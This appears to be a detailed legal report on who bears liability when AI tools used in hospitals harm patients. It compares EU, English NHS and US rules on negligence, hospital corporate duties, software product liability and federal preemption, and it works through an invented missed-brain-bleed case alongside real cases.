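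The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal had a limited effect on legal certainty for hospitals, because the proposal excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, criticises the assumption that such cases are no harder to prove than ordinary negligence. A doctor can't easily question a recommendation that rests on a spurious statistical pattern nobody can see. Without the directive, claims against EU hospitals for careless use of AI remain a matter for each country's own law.

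### Two safety cases in England

The AI Act and the new directive don't apply in England, though an English developer must follow them when it sells in the EU. The NHS uses two clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not it contains AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software.

Both standards require much the same work, led by a *clinical safety officer*, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The team records in a *hazard log* everything about the software that could harm a patient, and rates each hazard by how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains why it is acceptable in a *clinical safety case report*.

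The manufacturer's safety case can't replace the hospital's because each covers hazards the other party can't assess. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer might list a missing blood result as a hazard and control it by displaying a warning. The hospital might find a hazard the manufacturer could not have known about, such as the alert going to a screen at a nursing station that is empty for much of the night. The hospital could then send the alert to a phone the nurse in charge carries, and record who answers when that nurse is on a break.

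The hospital's officer has to review the safety case when the software or its use changes. A hospital that builds its own tool has to meet both standards. DCB0160 requires more preparation before use than Article 26 of the AI Act, which has no equivalent to the local safety case. However, unlike the Act, the standards have no schedule of fines, and breaching them does not in itself entitle a patient to compensation. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check for a new version before it starts a safety case.

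### Who pays when NHS staff make a mistake

An NHS hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, is vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees. Patients normally sue the trust rather than the doctor. NHS Resolution, another public body, handles the claims and pays them from a scheme that trusts contribute to.

A trust is also responsible for its own systems. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left and suffered permanent paralysis on one side of his body. The Supreme Court held that the trust had breached its duty by giving him misleading information. If a trust's chatbot gave a patient the same answer, the trust could hardly avoid liability by blaming the software.

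It is less clear whether a trust would be liable for a vendor's negligence, for example if the vendor's engineers broke the alert while servicing it. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court recognised that some organisations owe vulnerable people a duty they can't hand to a contractor, and used hospital patients as an example. The duty covers functions that are an integral part of the care the organisation has taken on. A patient could argue that watching for deterioration on a ward is such a function. The trust could cite *Farraj v King's Healthcare* (2009), in which the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for the negligence of an independent laboratory that processed a tissue sample. The patient in that case was not on the hospital's wards, so the precedent may not help much with a ward alert. No English court has settled the point for AI.

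Suing the developer is harder in England than it will be in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's 1985 rules, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

### Moving responsibility towards those who approve the tool

English courts judge doctors mainly by the *Bolam* test of 1957, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999) as a case where the court was willing to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology. A doctor who ignores a highly accurate tool therefore can't rely on custom alone.

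Berz nevertheless argues that a doctor does not have to use or follow a tool just because it outperforms doctors on average. A good average can hide systematic errors for minority groups, and the legal standard depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. In Berz's framework, a duty to use or rely on AI arises only if an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information to judge it. Some of that information must be available before the hospital adopts the tool, and some must come with each result. The framework moves part of the burden of justification from individual doctors to those who design, approve and endorse the system, although doctors remain responsible for bedside decisions.

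This would change less for an NHS trust than for its doctors, because the trust already pays when its doctors are negligent and often endorses the tool itself. A patient would have more reason to challenge the trust's decision to buy the alert, and the trust would need its DCB0160 safety case to defend that decision. The developer would be responsible only if the patient could sue it or the trust could recover money from it under their contract.

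The argument could help patients most with evidence, because they must still prove negligence while hospitals and developers hold most of the records. Berz argues that existing case law allows courts to draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information within its control. A trust that failed to keep its logs could then lose a case it might otherwise have won. That argument is weaker if the vendor holds the logs and the trust has no right to them, unless a court decides that the trust should have negotiated that right.

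The table compares what buying a tool leaves with the hospital. US device and product claims have their own sections.

| | European Union | England (NHS) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | Rights assessment for some Annex III uses, from December 2027 | The hospital's own safety case | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination risk |
| Duties during use | Staff training now; for devices, oversight, monitoring and logs from August 2028 unless the reform removes them | Keep the safety case up to date | Medicare's rules on hospital management, and civil rights duties |
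| Negligent staff | National law decides, and hospitals commonly pay | The trust pays | The hospital pays for its employees |
| Defective tool | The developer is liable without fault; French public hospitals can be too | The hospital is liable if negligent; it is unclear whether strict liability covers the software | The hospital is liable if negligent; courts hesitate to treat software as a product |
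| Changing the tool | The hospital can become the provider and manufacturer | Both safety standards can apply | The hospital can become the manufacturer |

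## When a patient sues the clinician or the hospital

Most American patients who sue over careless treatment bring a negligence claim under state law. They must convince the jury that each of four elements is more likely true than not: *duty*, *breach*, *causation* and *damage*.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman falls, hits her head, and has a CT scan in the example hospital's emergency department at eight in the evening. The hospital's CT program does not flag her scan, so the scan waits two hours in the radiologist's list. A radiologist from the independent group then reads it and reports no bleeding, but there is a small bleed. The emergency doctor sends her home, the bleed grows overnight, and she can no longer walk or live alone.

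### The claim against the radiologist

Duty is rarely in dispute. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care, even if the two never meet.

Breach means falling below the standard of care. Careful radiologists miss some bleeds, so the patient needs expert witnesses to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen this one. The radiologist's lawyer will argue that the bleed must have been very faint if software built to find bleeds missed it. The patient's lawyer will reply that the FDA cleared the software only to set the reading order, so an unflagged scan needs the same full reading as any other.

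The patient probably has the stronger argument. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of surgeons, reports that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and that judges expect doctors to verify critical information themselves. Jurors may see it differently, but so far researchers have tested this only with mock juries. According to AJMC (2026), it is also unknown whether reading a scan twice reduces a radiologist's liability when the AI has missed the finding.

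To prove causation, the patient must show that a correct reading would more likely than not have prevented her disability. Suppose the experts agree that prompt treatment prevents it in 60 out of 100 such patients, and that almost all of them develop it without treatment. At 60%, she meets the standard. At 40%, she would lose under the traditional rule, however careless the radiologist had been. Some states soften this rule by treating the lost chance itself as the injury. If her full losses came to $5 million, a 40% lost chance would be worth $2 million.

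Damage includes the cost of the patient's care, her lost earnings and her suffering, though many states cap compensation for suffering. If a colleague had caught the bleed within an hour and she had recovered fully, she would have no negligence claim worth bringing, even if the hospital had never tested the program.

### When the hospital pays for a clinician's mistake

A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. If the emergency doctor is an employee and ignored the patient's worsening headache, the hospital owes her compensation, however carefully it chose its software.

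The radiologist is a contractor, and ordinary employer liability does not extend to contractors whose work the hospital does not control. Many courts still let the patient sue the hospital under a doctrine called *apparent* or *ostensible agency*. The patient must usually show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on that. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed such a claim over contractors who treated an emergency patient. The patient had to show that the hospital held itself out as a provider of emergency care and that the patient looked to the hospital, not to a particular doctor, for treatment.

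The example patient fits this well because she went to a hospital and did not choose the person who read her scan. Some courts also require proof that she would have refused care had she known the radiologist was a contractor, but the trend is against that requirement. A hospital can defend itself with clear notices. In *Baptist Memorial Hospital System v. Sampson* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court rejected a claim of this kind because the hospital had posted signs and used consent forms stating that its emergency doctors were independent.

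Vicarious liability requires a negligent person. If the CT program alone failed and every clinician acted reasonably, the patient cannot recover this way, because current law treats software as a tool, not an employee. That rule is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, says that healthcare providers are the liable party in most states when an AI tool harms a patient. He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. A hospital might argue that it did not control an agent acting on its own, since control is the usual test for employer liability. That argument may not help the hospital much, because apparent agency does not depend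 on control, but the law is not settled.

### The hospital's own negligence

A patient can also sue the hospital for its own failures, under the doctrine of corporate negligence. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), which concerned a broken leg. Justice Schaefer wrote the opinion for the Illinois Supreme Court.

Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game in November 1960. The doctor on emergency call at the Charleston hospital put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, turned dark and went cold. Over three days the doctor cut the cast open in stages, and the nurses saw blood and other seepage. After two weeks Darling moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where a specialist found that pressure from the cast had cut off the blood supply. Surgeons there tried to save the leg but eventually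 amputated it below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000 before trial. The jury valued the case at $150,000, which left the hospital owing $110,000.

The hospital argued that a corporation can't practise medicine, so it had no power to direct a doctor. It said it had done enough by choosing its doctors carefully and following the custom of other local hospitals. The court disagreed and upheld the verdict, finding that either of two failures was enough to support it. The hospital had too few trained nurses able to recognise the gangrene and report it to management, and it had neither reviewed the doctor's work nor required a consultation. The court also refused to reduce the judgment to the $100,000 limit of the hospital's insurance policy.

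Schaefer treated custom as useful but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, and quoted a 1932 ruling about tugboats that went to sea without working radios. The judge in that case had observed that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards had the same status as custom, and helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known.

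Courts have also moved further in this direction for doctors. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts follow, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement gives less weight to customary practice and more to reasonable care.

The second leading case began in 1978, when Linda Thompson injured her head in a collision between her car and a school bus in Pennsylvania. The hospital's staff knew she was taking a blood thinner for heart disease. A general practitioner who was allowed to treat patients there, but was not on emergency duty that day, took charge of her care and admitted her to intensive care. Over the next three days she lost movement in her left foot and then in her whole left side. The doctor then transferred her to another hospital,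 where tests showed a large bleed in her brain. She had not regained the use of her left side when she left that hospital.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Thompson and her husband argued that the staff had watched her deteriorate and done nothing, and that the hospital had ignored its own rules on consulting specialists. The trial judge dismissed the hospital from the case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed the claim against it to proceed, in an opinion by Justice Zappala with two justices dissenting. The court held that a jury could find the hospital negligent, and adopted four duties that a hospital owes its patients directly and can't delegate. A patient suing under these duties doesn't have to prove first that a doctor was negligent.

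The court also limited liability to cases where the hospital knew or should have known of the defect or procedure that caused the harm, and where its negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing that harm.

*Thompson* binds only Pennsylvania courts. Many other states recognise some form of corporate negligence but differ on its scope, and Pennsylvania judges still disagree about it. In December 2023 the state's Superior Court upheld a trial judge's decision to end a corporate negligence claim against Wilkes-Barre General Hospital before it reached the jury. Judge Olson (2023) agreed with the result but wrote separately because earlier cases had "created some confusion". Judge Kunselman (2023) dissented and would have let the jury decide.

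### Applying the four duties to software

The left column below is decided law in Pennsylvania, and the right column is inference, since neither *Darling* nor *Thompson* involved software.

| Duty adopted in *Thompson* | What it could mean for purchased AI |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to keep facilities and equipment safe and adequate | Test the tool before use, install updates, and switch it off if it stops working properly |
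| Select and retain only competent physicians | Examine the evidence for a tool before buying it, and again before renewing the licence |
| Oversee everyone who practises medicine in the hospital | Check how staff use the tool, for example whether radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully |
| Adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care | Write down who responds to a flag and what staff do when the tool is down, and check that they do it |

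The hospital's duty to provide safe equipment is the easiest to apply to AI. A program that sorts CT scans is equipment in any ordinary sense, and patients have already sued a hospital for failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Hashimoto and colleagues also think a hospital could breach this duty if it skips updates or keeps a tool that performs poorly, though their reasoned opinion is not a legal precedent.

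The duty to select carefully is harder to extend to AI. A hospital that appoints a surgeon checks the surgeon's licence, training and history of errors. A patient could argue that it should check a sepsis model's record in the same way, but a court may be reluctant to treat a program like a job applicant. Courts also usually compare a hospital's care with that of an average hospital, and standard practice for AI is still forming. A hospital that never tested its AI locally can argue that many others skip this test too, but under *Darling* custom is not a complete defence.

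Oversight is the weakest basis for a claim against the hospital. Courts seldom expect a hospital to supervise each treatment decision as it happens, so they are unlikely to require it to check every output of the CT program. In *Thompson*, the state's hospital association argued that daily review of every doctor's judgment was unrealistic. It is easier to argue that a hospital should notice a pattern, such as a month in which the program flagged almost nothing.

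The rules a hospital adopts can also be used against it. If its AI policy promises a check every three months and nobody carries it out, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the policy as evidence that the check was feasible. That follows directly from how *Darling* treated bylaws. A hospital is therefore safer if its policy promises only the checks its staff will carry out.

The knowledge requirement may matter most in the example. Suppose the hospital replaced its CT scanner in March and the program began to miss more bleeds. If a radiologist emailed the IT department about three missed bleeds, the hospital knew. If nobody tracked the misses, the patient must show that the hospital should have known, which depends on whether a reasonable hospital would retest the program after changing scanners. Failing to check is therefore a poor defence, though it makes the patient's case harder to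 prove.

In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about a patient who had received defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals considered how far a hospital's duty to investigate products should go. It decided that it lacked the evidence to say whether a hospital should do its own research, read the medical literature or follow its own patients. It thought a duty would be unwise if hospitals would merely repeat the FDA's work with far less data. But if federal law already required hospitals to investigate, the court saw little reason to shield a hospital from liability for doing so carelessly.

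That reasoning applies differently to AI, because a hospital that tests an unreviewed sepsis alert, or tries a cleared tool on its own patients, does more than repeat the FDA's work. A patient could also argue that a hospital that neglected its federal duty to look for discrimination in decision tools should be liable if the tool's bias contributed to the injury. But a small hospital may have nobody able to evaluate a model, and the *Parker* court warned about the cost of duties that add little safety. A court could reasonably expect more of a hospital with 400 beds than of one with 25.

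### Why hospitals seldom face strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if it took every possible care. The rule applies to those in the business of selling the product. US courts usually hold that a hospital sells treatment, which is a service, and uses products to provide it. In *Parker*, the court refused to impose strict liability on the hospital for the jaw implants, although they went into the patient's body. A strict liability claim against the hospital is weaker still for the CT program, because the patient never received or saw it.

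Judges also reason that a hospital has little influence over how a product is designed, and that strict liability for every device would raise the cost of care. Choosing a tool does not make a hospital a seller, though a patient could point out that the hospital itself chose the CT program, whereas the treating doctor chose the implant in *Parker*. A hospital that licenses its own sepsis model to other hospitals is selling it, and so could face strict liability claims from their patients.

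Negligence remains the patient's main claim against the hospital. A hospital that chose, tested and maintained a program with reasonable care is not liable for a hidden defect. If the clinicians were careful too, the patient can recover only from the developer. Sheppard, a researcher quoted by AJMC (2026), says software companies rarely face much risk of liability, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag".

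### How few cases there are

Mello and Guha searched 803 court cases for precedents and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, most of which was not AI. Some of the decisions were outside healthcare. The medical cases fell into three groups.

- Some patients were harmed by defects in software that manages care or resources. *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta* is the microscope case mentioned above. Because the software handled administrative functions, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. That can help patients, since many states add hurdles to malpractice claims, such as a sworn statement from an expert at the start.
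- Others sued after a doctor relied on software when deciding about their care, as in the *Sampson v. HeartWise* case over a heart-screening program.
- A third group involved software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a fatal dose of morphine. The plaintiffs sued the doctors, a technician and the clinic.

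Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design flaw, because showing that the software had produced an error was not enough. They also found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from other software, so a ruling on an old drug-ordering program might shape a case about a neural network. Their count dates from 2024 and covers only cases that produced a judge's decision, so it misses lawsuits that settled before a ruling.

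In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented US malpractice case "where AI was central to the claim". Her statement is better evidence than a search of judgments because insurers hear of claims long before courts rule on them, but it is now more than a year old. Hashimoto and colleagues still called formal precedent scarce in June 2026.

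Two recent suits concern sinus surgery in Texas. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough each had a stroke after the same surgeon operated on them using the TruDi Navigation System, which tracks instruments inside the head and has included machine learning since 2021. Both allege that its AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Acclarent, the main defendant, denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system.

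Both cases were still open when Reuters reported on them in February 2026. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) describes what appears to be the Fernihough case, in which a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The patient claims strict product liability as well as negligence. Both suits are mainly about a device, so they may offer little guidance on what a hospital must do before it buys one.

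Other recent filings partly resemble the example. *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a Georgia complaint that accuses outside radiology firms of misreading a CT scan and also names the hospital, St. Francis Emory Healthcare. Stempniak does not mention AI, but a patient would probably sue the same kinds of defendants if an AI program had also misread the scan. *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026, does concern AI and medical advice. However, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the user relied on ChatGPT directly, so no hospital had chosen the tool.

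To work out what a court would require before a hospital installs CT software, the hospital's lawyer must therefore reason from cases about plaster casts, blood thinners and jaw implants.

### When the software and the radiologist both missed the bleed

Proving that the radiologist caused the injury takes one step: a correct reading would have led to treatment in time. Proving that the hospital's own negligence caused it takes several. Suppose the patient's lawyer establishes that the hospital never tested the program after it changed scanners. The lawyer must then persuade the jury that:

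1. a test would have shown that the program was missing bleeds;
2. the hospital would have had the fault corrected;
3. the corrected program would have flagged this scan;
4. the flag would have led the radiologist to see the bleed;
5. earlier treatment would have prevented the disability.

If each step were 85% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be about 44% likely, which is less than the law requires. Judges do not ask juries to multiply probabilities this way, but the calculation shows why the hospital's lawyers would attack every step.

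The fourth link is especially difficult for the patient. If the bleed was faint, the radiologist might have missed it even with a flag, and if it was obvious, the hospital will say the radiologist should have seen it without one. The two-hour wait doesn't strengthen her claim, because the same misreading at ten past eight would have harmed her just as much. The wait would matter if the radiologist had read the scan correctly at ten o'clock, too late for treatment to work. The radiologist may then have done nothing wrong, and the claim would depend on the program and on the hospital's decision to let it set the order of the queue.

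The radiologist's mistake does not automatically excuse the hospital. An injury can have more than one legal cause, and *Thompson* requires only that the hospital's negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. A hospital that bought the program to get urgent scans read sooner can't easily call a late or hurried reading unforeseeable. Its better argument is that the program was meant only to set the order in which radiologists read scans, not to help interpret them. Evidence that radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully would weaken that argument, particularly if managers knew.

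A patient suing the hospital may not need to explain why the model failed. Evidence that the program had missed 12 of the last 40 bleeds and that nobody had counted could be enough to show that the hospital was careless. If this inference from the ordinary rules is right, a negligence claim is simpler in one respect than a claim over the software's design. To prove the third link, though, an expert would want to run the stored scan through both the version in use that night and a corrected one. The expert can't do that if the developer has replaced the old version and kept no copy.

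The Texas litigation shows how hard it can be to find out what happened. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* describes a patient who asked a court for evidence before filing any lawsuit over an AI-assisted sinus operation. She had already sought it from the surgeon and the maker of another device, but apparently still could not tell what had gone wrong. In Ralph's suit, her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That supports Ralph's claim that the system misled him, but it doesn't settle whether a careful surgeon would have noticed. One of the two suits alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. The reports are unconfirmed, and wider use of the system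 could explain part of the increase. TruDi's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

If the jury finds both the radiologist and the hospital at fault, it usually assigns each a percentage. Suppose it values the example patient's losses at $5 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the radiologist and 30% to the hospital for failing to test. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital owes $1.5 million. Other states let the patient collect the whole sum from either defendant, so the hospital may have to pay more if the radiologist's insurance runs out. The hospital may then try to recover some of the money from the developer under their contract.

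If the patient can also prove apparent agency, the hospital is liable for the radiologist's 70% as well, and she does not need the five-step chain to hold the hospital liable. Her lawyer may well prefer that route, because it requires only a careless reading and a patient who trusted the hospital. Courts could therefore continue to issue few rulings on hospitals' own duties towards software, even as lawsuits over AI-assisted care become more common.

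## When a patient sues the developer

The woman whose brain bleed the CT program failed to flag can also sue the program's developer. She has good reason to, because the developer designed the program and the radiologist's insurance may not cover a lifetime of care. Her lawyer would probably plead product liability, with ordinary negligence as a fallback. Some states, including Virginia, treat product claims as a form of negligence.

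### Proving that a model is defective

US courts recognise three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a pump that leaves the factory with a cracked seal. This fits software badly, because every copy of a program is the same, though it might cover a corrupted installation at one hospital.
- A *design defect* affects every copy. In most states the patient must show that the developer could have used a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a safer version that was practical to build.
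- A *failure to warn* means that the maker knew or should have known of a risk and did not give adequate warnings or instructions about it.

A missed bleed does not by itself prove any of these. Suppose the program misses 10 of every 100 small bleeds and the developer says so in the manual. The miss is then consistent with the design, and the patient has to show that a better design was available.

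In *Shears v. Ethicon* (2024), a suit over surgical mesh, a federal appeals court applied West Virginia law and held that the alternative design must substantially reduce the risk of the patient's injury but need not eliminate it, according to McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law*.

The patient must still show that the better design would have flagged her own scan. Suppose her expert trains a version on more scans of small bleeds, and it misses 6 in 100 bleeds instead of 10. If it still catches everything the old version caught, it finds 4 of the 10 bleeds that the old version missed. On those figures alone, there is a 40% chance that it would have flagged her scan, which is too low to prove causation. If it missed only 3, the chance would be 70%. As in her claim against the hospital, running the stored scan through both versions would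 settle the question.

The developer will also ask about false alarms. A program that flags every scan catches every bleed but doesn't separate scans with bleeds from those without, so the patient's comparison has to cover both missed bleeds and false alarms.

A patient has a stronger case if they can point to a known gap in the training data than if they can show only that the model made an error. *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* discusses a hypothetical model that recommends the wrong cancer drug dose for a Black patient because its developer trained it mainly on data from White patients. If the labelling did not mention this gap, the patient could claim failure to warn, and might also claim a design defect. The patient can identify both the flaw and an alternative design, which plaintiffs could not do in many of the software cases that Mello and Guha studied.

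### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023*, most US decisions and the American Law Institute's two main summaries of the subject suggest that intangible items such as computerised information are not products. Courts seem to see healthcare software as more like a service because it only gives recommendations and the physician decides. In 2026 the firm still found courts reluctant to treat standalone advisory software as a product (*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*).

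Lawsuits over consumer chatbots are testing that view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that its app was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design claim proceed, treating the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, 2025). The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

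The distinction between design and content could help the woman with the brain bleed. A flag on a CT scan is hardly an expression of ideas, so a complaint about missing flags concerns design. The distinction would help a patient less if a language model had written a wrong diagnosis in sentences, because the developer could argue that the complaint concerns content.

The main developers still dispute that their chatbots are products. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google made a similar argument in May 2026 about the changing outputs of chatbots (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California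 court has grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, but this did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

A patient can win a negligence claim against a developer without proving that the software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, although the state's law hasn't settled whether such features are products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

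The FDA's clearance of the CT program may also count as some evidence that the program is a product, because the FDA regulates devices and not the practice of medicine. The sepsis alert is harder to classify because it is part of a health record system. The closest precedent is a case about a screen for entering orders.

### The case against a health record vendor

In April 2016 a surgeon at a Virginia hospital removed the gallbladder of a 25-year-old man with sleep apnea. She wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software from Cerner, a large health record vendor, and chose "daily" and "once" from its menus. The "once" option set the order to start at 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy.

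The entry screen kept showing 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that feature. The new start time appeared on a later list of 30 orders. This order was last, and the software let the surgeon approve all of them without scrolling down. Nobody monitored the patient's oxygen overnight, and the nurses missed a vital-signs check due at about nine. The surgeon found him unresponsive at about 10:30. He has brain damage and cannot walk independently.

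His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ended the case, but the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) revived it by two votes to one. The federal appeals court made several rulings that other patients could use:

- Her experts could rely on industry standards for usable screens, even though the software had federal certification for its safety design.
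- She did not have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses or the hospital. To escape liability on that ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's error had entirely replaced its own as the cause.
- In 2009 a doctor at another hospital had complained that the software moved a drug order to the next morning. The complaint was enough for a jury to find that Cerner knew of the danger and should have warned users.

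The court did not publish the decision as binding precedent, and it only sent the case to trial. The claims were for negligence, so the court did not need to decide whether strict liability covers software. A screen that displays the wrong time is also much easier to criticise than a neural network. The obvious alternative was to show the real start time, and the surgeon testified that she had not seen the problem in a competitor's system. The woman in the CT example has no such visible fault to show a jury.

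The hospital's settings also contributed to the problem. If a sepsis alert fails because of a threshold the hospital chose, the vendor will blame the hospital, as Cerner did. Under *Lowe*, the hospital's choice does not clear the vendor, but it gives the patient another reason to sue the hospital.

### Whether warning the clinician is enough

Under the *learned intermediary rule*, makers of drugs and medical devices usually don't have to warn patients directly. They can satisfy their duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who decides what to tell the patient. If the CT program's manual says that it misses more bleeds on images from older scanners, the patient can't hold the developer liable merely for not telling her. She would have to show that the warning was missing or inadequate, and that an adequate one would have changed what the radiologist or the hospital did.

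The rule that a manufacturer only has to warn the doctor assumes that the doctor chose the product for the patient and knew its risks. That assumption fits poorly when a hospital runs a program on every head scan and the radiologist may never have seen the manual. The Washington Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), after a patient suffered serious complications from robotic prostate surgery. The robot's maker argued that it only had to warn the surgeon. The court held that it also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it.

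The ruling rests on a Washington statute, so other states may not follow it. It helps a patient only if the developer failed to warn the hospital. If the developer did give a warning, the patient has a weaker claim against the developer and a stronger one against the hospital, because the warning proves that the hospital knew of the risk. A hospital should therefore have someone read each vendor safety notice and record what the hospital did about it.

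### When federal law blocks the claim

*Preemption* is the rule that federal law can block claims under state law. Section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement, because it holds the maker liable for not designing or labelling the device differently. Whether the verdict conflicts with federal law depends on what the FDA required of the device, which depends on how the device reached the market.

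Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) route as equivalent to an older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA's review was "focused on equivalence, not safety" and the agency had not required any particular design that a jury's verdict could contradict. At the time, the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full premarket approval.

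In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the Riegels' claims over the design, manufacture and labelling of a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. A manufacturer generally can't change an approved device in ways that affect its safety without the FDA's permission, so a verdict that required a different design would add to the federal requirements. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design.

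The Supreme Court has not decided whether federal law blocks patients' claims over devices that came through the De Novo route, and lower courts have given little guidance. Patients can argue that only premarket approval, the strictest review, should block their claims. Makers can reply that the FDA grants a De Novo request only if it has reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and often attaches special controls, rules for that type of device. Makers have some support from an older ruling, *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), in which a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed warning rules for tampons blocked a failure-to-warn claim, although tampons do not need premarket approval.

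The CT program has 510(k) clearance, so *Lohr* applies and the woman's claims should survive. The developer's best counterargument is that the FDA has special controls for software that sorts scans by urgency, adopted in 2018 after a De Novo request for a stroke program. These controls require developers to test the software and describe the situations in which it may fail. This argument is weak against a design claim, because the controls do not specify how the model must work. It is a little stronger against a claim that the label should have included more information.

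A developer that relies on preemption must also stress that its program is a regulated medical device, which makes it awkward to argue that the program is only a service. Section 521 applies only to devices, so the scribe's developer cannot use it. Neither can the vendor of a sepsis alert that the FDA has never reviewed, at least while the vendor maintains that the alert is not a device. Few AI developers have the full protection of *Riegel*, since the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* counted only three AI devices with premarket approval in 2024.

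### What the licence did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*

In August 2015, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who else had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, who licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff gave patients up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office. Employees there entered them into the company's software, which marked each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the results.

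The software's report marked Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. A nurse practitioner at the clinic reviewed the report with him in September and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health apart from advice about weight, exercise and tobacco. He collapsed and died on October 5. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. Under the licence, HeartWise processed the patient reports, while the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The trial judge ruled for all the defendants before trial. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court reversed about half of that judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*.

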